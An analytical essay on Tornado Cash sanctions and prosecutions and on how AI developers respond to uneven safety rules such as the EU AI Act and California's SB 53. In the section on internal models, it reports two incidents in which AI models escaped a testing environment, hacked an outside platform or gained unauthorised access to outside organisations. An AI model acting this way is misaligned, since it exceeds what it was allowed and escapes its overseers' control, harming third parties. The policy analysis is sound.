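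Three developers, Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev, launched the pools in 2019 and gave up the power to change them in 2020. After that, nobody could block a user, reverse a withdrawal or close a pool without changing Ethereum itself. Holders of a token called TORN could vote on other parts of the project. When an attacker seized control of the voting in May 2023, the pools kept working as before.

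However, the founders kept some services running. Most people reached the pools through a website, and many paid "relayers" to submit withdrawals for them so that the new address needed no ether of its own. Much of the later litigation was about how far these services made the founders operators of a business.

### What websites, code hosts and issuers did

On August 8, 2022, OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, added Tornado Cash's website and contract addresses to its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with them. According to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*, the Treasury said criminals had used the tool to launder more than $7 billion, including at least $455 million stolen for North Korea. The $7 billion figure looks too high. The tracing company Elliptic put the criminal proceeds at about $1.5 billion and thought $7 billion was roughly the total that had ever passed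 through the tool.

Companies that dealt with Tornado Cash reacted within days. The main website went offline. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, removed the project and suspended its developers' accounts. Infura and Alchemy, which connect many digital wallets to Ethereum, blocked requests to the listed contracts, and some exchanges refused transfers involving them.

The stablecoin issuer Circle froze about $75,000 of its tokens at the listed addresses. Tether, another issuer, declined to act at first, saying that no authority had asked it to. Neither company could freeze the ether pools, which held most of the money.

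Some of these firms went further than the law required. In September OFAC explained that Americans could still copy, discuss and teach the code, and GitHub then restored it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had already republished a copy for teaching. As a prank, someone had also sent small sums from the pools to celebrities, who could not refuse the payments and so may technically have received sanctioned money. OFAC said it would not prioritize such cases.

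### Fewer users, but refilled pools

Brownworth and colleagues used Ethereum's public records from January 2020 to December 2023 to measure how the sanctions affected use of Tornado Cash. Average weekly transactions in the ether pools fell by 72 per cent after the sanctions. Deposits dropped from about 1,184 a week to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. The number of new addresses making deposits fell by roughly three-quarters. TORN's total market value fell by 60 per cent within days, from a peak of about $40 million.

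The study compares averages before and after the sanctions, without a similar unsanctioned tool as a control. Crypto prices had slumped that year, which may explain some of the decline. But use fell sharply when the sanctions were announced, so they were probably the main cause.

Users rushed to withdraw money from Tornado Cash's pools in August 2022, but deposits then slowly overtook withdrawals again. On average, the pools for 0.1, 1 and 10 ether held more after the sanctions than before them, and only the 100-ether pool held less. This comparison slightly overstates the recovery because the earlier average includes the first months of 2020, when the pools were new and nearly empty. The two smallest pools did recover to their levels just before the sanctions, but the 10-ether pool did less well.

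A pool's privacy depends as much on how many people use it as on how many deposits it holds. A pool with 1,000 deposits hides a thief poorly if ten people made all of them. Sanctions deter law-abiding users first. That leaves criminals fewer people to hide among, so sanctions can make the tool less useful to them without changing its code. The loss of privacy seems to have been greatest in the 100-ether pool, the most convenient one for moving large sums.

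Criminals nevertheless came back to Tornado Cash. In 2023, American and European police seized the servers of ChipMixer and Sinbad, two big mixing services that had operators. In March 2024, Elliptic reported that North Korea's hackers had returned to Tornado Cash with money stolen from HTX. Closing these services pushed some of the criminal business to one that couldn't be closed, a shift similar to regulatory arbitrage.

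### The businesses that assemble blocks

Ethereum adds a block of transactions to its ledger about every 12 seconds. Specialised businesses called builders assemble blocks from transactions they choose. A proposer, picked at random from the people and firms that have put up ether as security, then selects which of these blocks to add. If every builder refused Tornado Cash transactions, the pools would still exist but hardly anyone could use them.

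Builders are a plausible control point because there are so few of them. Twelve produced about 79 per cent of the blocks that Brownworth and colleagues studied. Several large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions for a year after the sanctions. On August 17, 2023, a federal judge in Texas upheld the sanctions, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89 per cent of blocks had stopped including these transactions. From then until December, Titan Builder, which made 10.6 per cent of blocks, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the leading builders processed.

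Brownworth and colleagues conclude that builders were waiting for legal clarity. That may be right, but prosecutors announced criminal charges against Storm and Semenov on August 23, six days after the ruling. The data cannot show whether a builder that changed its policy in the last week of August was responding to the ruling, the arrest or both.

The study calls Ethereum's resistance to censorship fragile because it depended so heavily on Titan. But losing 89 per cent of builders costs a user very little. If builders that accept Tornado Cash make a share s of all blocks, and their blocks come at random, a user waits 12/s seconds on average:

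| Share of blocks open to Tornado Cash | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12 seconds |
| 50% | 24 seconds |
| 10.6% | just under 2 minutes |
| 1% | 20 minutes |
| 0.1% | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Even if only 1 per cent of blocks came from builders willing to include Tornado Cash transactions, someone hiding stolen money would happily wait for one. Refusal therefore works only if almost all builders take part, and since anyone may become a builder, a government would need to persuade newcomers too. Each bank that refuses a customer, by contrast, removes an account that the customer has to replace.

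Proposers changed their behaviour even less. The two largest, with about 40 per cent of blocks between them, accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions throughout. Those blocks paid fees 15 to 23 per cent lower than others. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post by two of the study's researchers, infers from this that large proposers value resistance to censorship for its own sake. The inference seems too strong. A proposer normally takes the highest bid available at that moment, which can still be lower than the average block pays, so proposers who never changed their software would produce the same figures.

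### Can a government sanction code?

Six users of Tornado Cash, with funding from Coinbase, sued the Treasury a month after the sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The outcome depended on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person or entity has an interest.

The Texas judge ruled for the Treasury in 2023. He treated the founders and the TORN holders as an association, which counts as an entity, and held that the smart contracts were the association's property. He reasoned that a smart contract resembles a standing offer that anyone may accept, and that the association had an interest in the contracts because their use could bring it fees. He also rejected the users' free-speech argument because they could still donate by other means.

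In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision. It reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others out. After more than a thousand volunteers took part in the 2020 procedure that made the pools permanent, nobody could keep anyone from using them, including the North Korean hackers the Treasury wanted to stop. The court also found that the pools were not contracts in the legal sense, because there was no other party to make an agreement with, and that they were not services, because no one performed any work when a user called them. The judges acknowledged that the hackers were a real danger but said Congress would have to update the law.

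The ruling covered only contracts that nobody can change, so the Treasury could still sanction people, companies and programs with an owner. In March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list altogether, citing novel legal and policy issues, but left Semenov on it. The following month the Texas judge declared the original designation unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it, which prevented a later administration from simply restoring it.

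### Pertsev and the Dutch court

Dutch police arrested Pertsev, a Russian living in the Netherlands, two days after the sanctions. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion of ether from 36 thefts and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison.

Pertsev argued that he had built a tool for lawful privacy and could not stop anyone from abusing it. The judges answered that the pools worked exactly as he and his partners had designed them. The developers had combined anonymity with concealment and had built in no effective way to identify users or refuse stolen money. Pertsev knew of the thefts and kept working on the project. In the court's view, he had accepted the considerable chance that criminals would go on using it, which can be enough for intent under Dutch law.

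On this reasoning, giving up control does not protect a developer and may make things worse, because choosing to make a program unstoppable is part of the offence. A developer who publishes such a program cannot comply afterwards, so the only safe time to act is before release. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 a Dutch court let him await the appeal at home with an electronic tag.

### The partial verdict against Storm

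The American case was about running a business. Prosecutors charged Storm, a US citizen living in Washington state, with three conspiracies: to launder money, to violate sanctions and to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Semenov faced the same charges but remained abroad, beyond the prosecutors' reach.

Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to dismiss the case in 2024. He argued that a money transmitter must control the money it transmits, and that prosecuting him punished speech. Failla rejected both arguments. She read the statute, which covers transferring funds for the public "by any and all means", as not requiring control of the funds. She accepted that code can express ideas, but held that what it does when run is not speech. Even if it were, she reasoned, the laws against money laundering target conduct and have nothing to do with opinions.

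At the trial in July 2025, prosecutors focused on the parts of Tornado Cash that its founders could still change. They said Storm helped run and pay for the website, profited from TORN, and could have added real checks. After the Ronin theft, the founders had made the website reject addresses on the sanctions list. Prosecutors called this a gesture, because a thief could move the money to a new address first. The defence replied that anybody could bypass the website, so better checks there would not have stopped a competent thief.

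The jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting count, which carries up to five years in prison, and could not agree on the other two. After Todd Blanche's memo of April 2025, prosecutors had dropped the allegation that Storm failed to register with FinCEN, so the count covered only transmitting money that he knew came from crime. Storm asked Failla to set the conviction aside, arguing that failing to stop criminals is different from intending to help them. In March 2026 prosecutors said they wanted to retry him on the two undecided counts and proposed doing so in October.

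The Justice Department had meanwhile softened its general policy. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its criminal division, told an industry audience that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He said the department would not bring new cases on the charge of which Storm was convicted if the software is truly decentralised, only automates transfers between users, and gives its developer no custody or control of users' money. The promise didn't end the case against Storm, and because it isn't law, another administration could withdraw it.

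### Samourai Wallet, where the developers ran a server

Samourai Wallet was a bitcoin app whose users kept their own private keys, so its developers, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, never held anyone's coins. It was like Tornado Cash in that respect, but its mixing feature, Whirlpool, depended on a central server that the two men ran. The server grouped users and coordinated joint payments in which observers could not easily match inputs to outputs, and Samourai collected fees.

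That gave the authorities something to seize. In April 2024 they arrested both men and took down the web domain and servers, some of which were in Iceland, and Whirlpool stopped working. An anonymous group later relaunched a version from the published code, which the authorities could not withdraw.

Rodriguez and Hill pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to run a business that transmitted criminal money. That November, Rodriguez received a five-year prison sentence and Hill a four-year one. The case was easier to prosecute because Rodriguez had described mixing in a private message as "money laundering for bitcoin" and Hill had recommended the app on a dark-web forum. Because both pleaded guilty, no appeals court has ruled on whether software developers who never hold customers' money can be money transmitters.

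FinCEN's 2019 guidance treats a person who provides an anonymising service as a money transmitter, but not a person who supplies anonymising software. In August 2023 FinCEN officials told prosecutors that Samourai's lack of custody suggested it fell outside the money transmitter rules. Prosecutors later said that this was an informal opinion and did not bind them.

Bitcoin Fog is a simpler case. Roman Sterlingov ran the mixer, which took custody of customers' bitcoin, and he mostly disputed that he was its operator. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction, finding the forensic evidence tying him to the service reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

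| Tool | Who could stop it | What happened to the people | What happened to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Fog | Its operator | Conviction upheld on appeal | Closed |
| Samourai's Whirlpool | The developers, through their server | Two guilty pleas | Closed, then relaunched by others |
| Tornado Cash pools | Nobody | One Dutch conviction, one partial US verdict | Still running |

The less control the developers kept, the harder it was to convict them and to shut down the tool. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the same problem arises with AI models whose trained weights anyone can download.

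### Should publishing code make a developer liable?

Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Green, rely on free-speech cases from the 1990s, when American courts began to treat source code as speech after a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, challenged export controls on encryption. They argue that if a government can punish someone for publishing a privacy tool, it can also suppress encrypted messaging. Prosecutors reply that they charged Storm for operating and profiting from a service. They say a person can publish the same code without doing either, and Green, who did so, was not charged.

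That reply is convincing for the American cases but less so for the Dutch one. The 's-Hertogenbosch court relied on Pertsev's continued work on the project, but it also blamed the design. A programmer who published an identical design and then stopped working on it might be safe in New York but still at risk in the Netherlands.

A second objection is that nearly every maker of a widely used tool knows that some of its users are criminals, and the law doesn't usually hold a carmaker responsible for getaway drivers. Prosecutors answer that Storm knew about particular thefts as they happened, and that he kept the website running and earned money while stolen funds came in. But a developer often learns of misuse only after release. Although the developer can then obey a duty to stop maintaining the website, nobody can obey a duty to stop the program, so imposing the second duty would only deter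 future developers.

Developers did respond to the prosecutions. Within weeks of the Samourai arrests, the company behind the rival Wasabi Wallet barred Americans and then closed its own mixing service. Phoenix, a bitcoin payment wallet that was never a mixer, left the American app stores and returned a year later, after Blanche's memo. Wasabi's retreat is the deterrence prosecutors presumably wanted. Phoenix's withdrawal supports the civil-liberties groups' case, since its makers pulled a lawful product because they couldn't tell where the legal line was. One of the Clarity Act exemptions that worry police groups would draw that line at control, so that a developer who cannot move users' money is not a money transmitter.

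### Tornado Cash in late 2026

Thieves still use the pools. *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after two months of silence, a hacker who had stolen $270 million began moving tens of millions into Tornado Cash. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *DeFi Accountability Issues Exposed By Binance Hack* say the Binance theft shows what is at stake in Britain's review of financial crime in decentralised finance.

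A flaw in the cryptography may now stop Tornado Cash, which the sanctions failed to do. On December 6, 2026, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development, warned that the cryptographic system behind Tornado Cash and similar privacy apps is vulnerable to attacks from today's computers. It urged users to withdraw their money (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe.

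Most developers can fix a flaw by updating their software. Storm, Semenov and Pertsev gave up the ability to change Tornado Cash's pool contracts in 2020, so they can't fix them or obey a court order to change them. Each depositor has to notice the warning and withdraw, and each withdrawal reduces the anonymity of those who stay.

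## How AI developers respond to uneven safety rules

The largest AI developers are much easier to regulate than the Tornado Cash pools. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have known offices and executives, and they sell to customers in rich countries. In that respect they resemble Binance, whose history suggests that developers who need those customers will rarely leave a market over a safety rule. They will probably delay compliance while enforcement looks remote, change quickly when a regulator threatens their access to customers, and lobby throughout. Some will probably also claim to comply while privately doing something else, which outsiders would not see until an investigator obtained their messages.

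### The rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act is the most demanding law. It covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, on the EU market. Developers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The law presumes that a model is unusually powerful if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), a cutoff called a compute threshold. Developers of models above the threshold must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include cyberattacks and loss of human control.

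These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it can demand information, test a model, order safety measures and have a model restricted or withdrawn, though it prefers to start with technical discussions. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a developer can be fined just for refusing an information request.

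In 2026, the EU agreed to delay its rules for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The powers over general-purpose models started on time.

The Commission's AI Office supervises these models directly, so a developer can't choose a lenient national regulator as a crypto firm can under MiCA. Developers of high-risk systems still have some choice, because national authorities oversee those systems. Each member state must set up a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies test products under supervision. Ahern (2025) warns in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that differences between the sandboxes could tempt companies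 to pick the most convenient one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers above it must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which created the BitLicense, will oversee developers.

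China regulates services and has no compute threshold. A company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must follow content rules, and a service that could sway public opinion must also register and pass a security assessment. The penalties come mostly from older laws. Sun (2026) notes in *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation* that China added AI duties to its Cybersecurity Law from January 2026, and that its internet regulator announced the removal of 14,000 illegal AI-generated products that July.

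| Law | Compute threshold | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 for the heavier duties | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 for safety duties | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China's generative AI rules | None | Set by other laws |

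Most other countries require much less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other places that have sizeable markets or regional influence but no frontier developer. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Some of the most demanding drafts came from Kenya and Nigeria, which aren't usually counted among the strict regulators.

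### What the penalties are worth

In the comply-leave-evade model, a developer that ignores a market-access rule without moving has no moving cost, so M is zero. Evading the rule then costs less on average than complying if the chance of punishment, p, is below C/F. Suppose a developer with worldwide revenue of $10 billion would save $30 million a year by ignoring a rule.

| Penalty | F | Evasion pays if p is below |
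|---|---|---|
| South Korea's maximum | $20,000 | Always pays |
| California, one violation | $1 million | Always pays |
| New York, one repeat violation | $3 million | Always pays |
| EU maximum fine | $300 million | 10% |
| EU maximum fine plus a year's exclusion worth $1 billion | $1.3 billion | 2.3% |

A developer would probably save less than $30 million by not complying in California, since one that already has a safety policy can publish it cheaply. But even a saving of $2 million would exceed the fine for one violation, though the fines could add up if the state's attorney general counted many violations. Otherwise, compliance has to depend on other pressures, such as reputation, private lawsuits or employees, whom SB 53 protects when they report dangers.

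In Europe, exclusion from the market matters more than the fine. If this developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine equals about 55 days of European sales. But the Commission might hesitate to exclude a popular American product. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A developer may expect its own government to shield it, much as crypto exchanges could after the pardons of 2025.

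The AI Office is also small, with 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models. That may be enough staff to watch those companies, but it is far too few to watch everyone who adapts their models.

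### OpenAI, Italy and threats to leave

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and that September the company announced an office in Dublin. Time magazine had by then published documents showing that OpenAI lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems from being classed as high-risk, and the threat seems to have been part of that campaign.

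By August 2026, an OpenAI policy executive was telling Euronews that the company had worked closely with the Commission on the AI Act and would continue to (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). This matches the prediction. OpenAI wanted both a lighter Act and European customers, and it kept serving those customers after getting only part of what it wanted in the Act.

Italy is a better test because a regulator acted. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it four weeks later with changes. It gave Europeans a form for objecting to training on their data, put its privacy notice where users would see it before signing up, and asked Italians to confirm their age. HTX, by contrast, took three years to settle with the British regulator. OpenAI was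 easy to identify and wanted to be in Italy, and the changes were fairly cheap.

OpenAI's block in Italy was less effective against users. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians made more use of tools for getting around blocks. Binance's American customers could use such tools too, but Binance helped them get around its restrictions, whereas nothing suggests that OpenAI helped Italians do so.

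In December 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company said was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. According to Sun, a court annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had set up its European headquarters in Ireland during the investigation, and the Italian authority had already passed the file to its Irish counterpart. So OpenAI's choice of a base within the EU affected which regulator it would deal with under privacy law. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can't choose their regulator in this way.

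Companies with less to lose behave differently. In January 2025 the Italian authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores. Some small services leave a market altogether. Sun reports that three more "nudifying" services, which make fake nude images from photographs, withdrew from Australia in June 2026 under pressure from the country's online safety regulator. Small crypto exchanges similarly stopped serving New York because of the BitLicense.

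### Late launches in Europe

A developer can also hold back a product while it works out what a rule requires. In the model, this is a temporary exit that costs the developer only the revenue from the months missed.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 (US and UK) | July 2023 | Under 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 (US and UK) | May 2024 | 10 months |
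| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 (US) | March 2025 | 18 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

All four products reached Europe. But these are well-known examples, so they leave out products that small companies never launched there and can't show how common delays are.

The delays are also weak evidence of how developers respond to safety rules. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models hadn't started when these products were late, and the publicly known causes involve privacy law. Ireland's data protection regulator said Google hadn't given it enough information about Bard, and it asked Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' posts. Sora was also late in Britain, which the AI Act doesn't cover. Meta went further in July 2024, saying it would keep its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of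 the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. It later excluded EU users from the licences of some open-weight models.

Regulators may also want a staged launch. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Sun reports that the Commission relied on model providers' cybersecurity duties and supported a staged release. Estimates of the harm regulation does by delaying European launches would need to exclude such cases.

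### Who signed the code of practice

The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers a standard way to comply with its rules. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

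Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Act still applies to Meta, and Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies some other way. Meta was disputing the burden of complying rather than leaving the European market, where its apps still serve hundreds of millions of people.

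Signing the code is also only a promise, like Binance's announcement that it would block Americans. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, but it has published no findings on whether any signatory follows the code. The high rate of signing strongly suggests that developers want to stay in Europe, but without such findings it is weak evidence that they have made their models safer.

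Researchers disagree about whether European compliance will help people elsewhere, and Schwab and colleagues set out both positions. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full paperwork only to Europeans, which costs little because the developer has already paid to build the model. Privacy law was different because companies had to rebuild their data systems and had little reason to maintain a weaker version for other countries. The opposing view is that the European code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and signatories will use the European standard everywhere because making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

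Each position may be right about different duties. A developer can vary its documents by country at almost no cost, but a safeguard trained into a model is harder to leave out for some customers. OpenAI's lobbying fits the second position to some extent. In August 2025 it asked California's governor to treat developers that had signed the EU code as complying with the state's rules. A company that has paid for one set of safety procedures would like to use it in as many places as possible.

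### Manus moves to Singapore

None of the large developers has done what BitMEX did in the Seychelles. The nearest case is Manus, an AI agent for tasks such as research and data analysis, which the Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect released in March 2025. The company built Manus partly on Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China.

In April 2025 the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for the AI company Manus. The US Treasury reportedly asked about the deal, because rules in force since January restrict American investment in Chinese AI. Benchmark's lawyers reportedly reasoned that the rules didn't apply, partly because Manus ran on other companies' models and partly because its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands. That summer Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore, laid off most of its Beijing staff and stopped serving China.

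The move appeared to succeed in December 2025, when Meta agreed to buy Manus for more than $2 billion and said that no Chinese ownership would remain. But in January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether the deal complied with its rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In March, China reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April, the country's main economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

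Manus relocated much more fully than BitMEX did. It moved staff to Singapore and actually gave up its Chinese customers, so neither a location rule nor a market-access rule should still have applied in China. China instead relied on where the company had developed its technology, which no later move can change. American officials had also considered more than the company's formal address. Manus's founders are in a similar position to BitMEX's founders, whom an American court could reach regardless of what the Seychelles allowed.

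The case is better evidence about M than about safety rules. Manus left China to get American money and access to American models, not to escape a safety law, and China objected to losing technology to a rival. A developer leaving California over SB 53 would meet no comparable obstacle from the state. The US government might object if the destination worried it, but in May 2025 it rescinded a licence requirement for exporting the weights of some advanced closed models before the requirement took effect. Still, any country that treats AI as a strategic asset has a motive to make it hard for developers to leave, a motive few governments had with crypto exchanges.

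Private companies can add their own obstacles to relocation. In September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, wherever they operate. A start-up that re-registers in Singapore but keeps its Chinese owners would therefore still lose access.

### Models that stay inside the company

If a rule applies only when a model is released, a developer can avoid it without relocating by keeping the model for its own use. A crypto exchange needs customers to earn money, but a developer can profit from an unreleased model by having it write software or help design the next model. Crypto regulation offers no precedent for dealing with this. Even models meant for sale spend some time in-house. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release.

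It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a company's internal use of an unreleased AI system. Pistillo starts from the wording that applies the act when a company puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". This seems to cover a company that uses its own system in Dublin, but doesn't obviously cover the same company using it in San Francisco. For internal use, a law about market access would then depend on where the company uses the system. However, another clause covers systems whose output people use in the EU, which could extend the act to use in San Francisco.

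Two exemptions complicate this, one for models and systems built and used solely for scientific research and development, and one for research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Pistillo proposes reading them together, so that the act covers internal use unless it serves only scientific research, and does not cover work on a model before the company starts using it. On that reading, the act would cover a model that handles a company's legal or personnel work. A model that only does AI research would have a better claim to the research exemption, even though many safety researchers worry most about AI that builds more capable AI.

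The gap is narrower for a model that the developer plans to sell. The Commission requires developers to notify it once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and Pistillo notes that the duty to manage systemic risk applies throughout a model's life, including development. A developer therefore has the strongest argument for staying outside the act if it never intends to release the model, or says it doesn't.

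Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested these exemptions. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Some of its questions were about security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

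Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who says the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official answered that the AI Office won't enforce the act during testing, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Competition authorities reason similarly when they pursue a foreign cartel for raising prices at home. If the courts accept the official's argument, the Commission can act after an escape, but it still couldn't inspect the testing environment beforehand, when an inspection would do the most good.

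California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models, and to send the state regular summaries of those assessments. The public sees less than the state does, because developers don't have to publish a report on a model until they deploy it. New York rewrote its act largely to match California's, so it should treat internal use similarly. China's rules for generative AI exempt organisations that don't offer the technology to the public. South Korea's law is aimed at businesses that develop AI and provide it to others, so it seems to leave out models that only their developer uses.

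### Models below the threshold

A strong model can also fall outside a law because its developer trained it efficiently. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. It adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

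If California counts operations as Kaplan does, the Claude models below 10^26 operations aren't frontier models under SB 53. The totals might differ, because the state counts any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning along with the original training run. A company that has trained any model above the threshold must still publish a risk plan, but the plan needs to cover only its frontier models, and a new model below the threshold needs no public report. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its smaller models anyway, but a less careful developer could lawfully publish nothing about such models.

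The EU's lower threshold also covers models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which California's misses. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk even though it is above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach. That power makes the EU's rules harder to avoid, but using it takes staff and time, and the developer can contest the designation. New York and South Korea use the same threshold as California, so developers can avoid it in the same way. China has no such threshold, and a small chatbot there may face the same registration as a large one.

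Fixed thresholds also become less useful as training gets more efficient. If developers halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, they could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with 10^25 in about three years and four months. After that, a newcomer could build an equally capable model without crossing even the EU's threshold. Faster progress would shorten this period proportionally.

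Kaplan's figures don't show that anyone limited a model's training to avoid a law. Computation is expensive, so developers would want to use less of it even if no law set a threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released before SB 53 passed, used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. But a company whose planned training run would end slightly above the threshold of 10^26 operations now has a reason to stop below it, and a regulator looking at the finished model would find it hard to tell whether the company was saving money or avoiding the law. It is similarly hard to tell whether the European seed producers who altered crops with radiation did so to avoid regulation.

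### Lobbying for one national rule

American developers have lobbied on a large scale, as Wu's account would predict. Their main aim has been preemption, a federal law that overrides state AI laws. OpenAI asked the Trump administration for it in March 2025. That summer the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Republicans tried again to pass preemption in November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The federal government joined a case against Colorado's AI law in April 2026.

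AI developers disagree about how strict safety rules should be. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules.

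In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill to override state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would have the leading developers audited twice a year, which California's SB 53 doesn't require.

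Congress has not passed a law preempting state AI rules. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing after the Democrats' midterm victory but thinks a federal standard is now possible. Preemption is worth more to a developer than a cheaper way to evade one state's rule, because it would remove the penalties in both California and New York, and any weaker rule that replaced them would also apply to competitors.

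### Would strict rules push development abroad?

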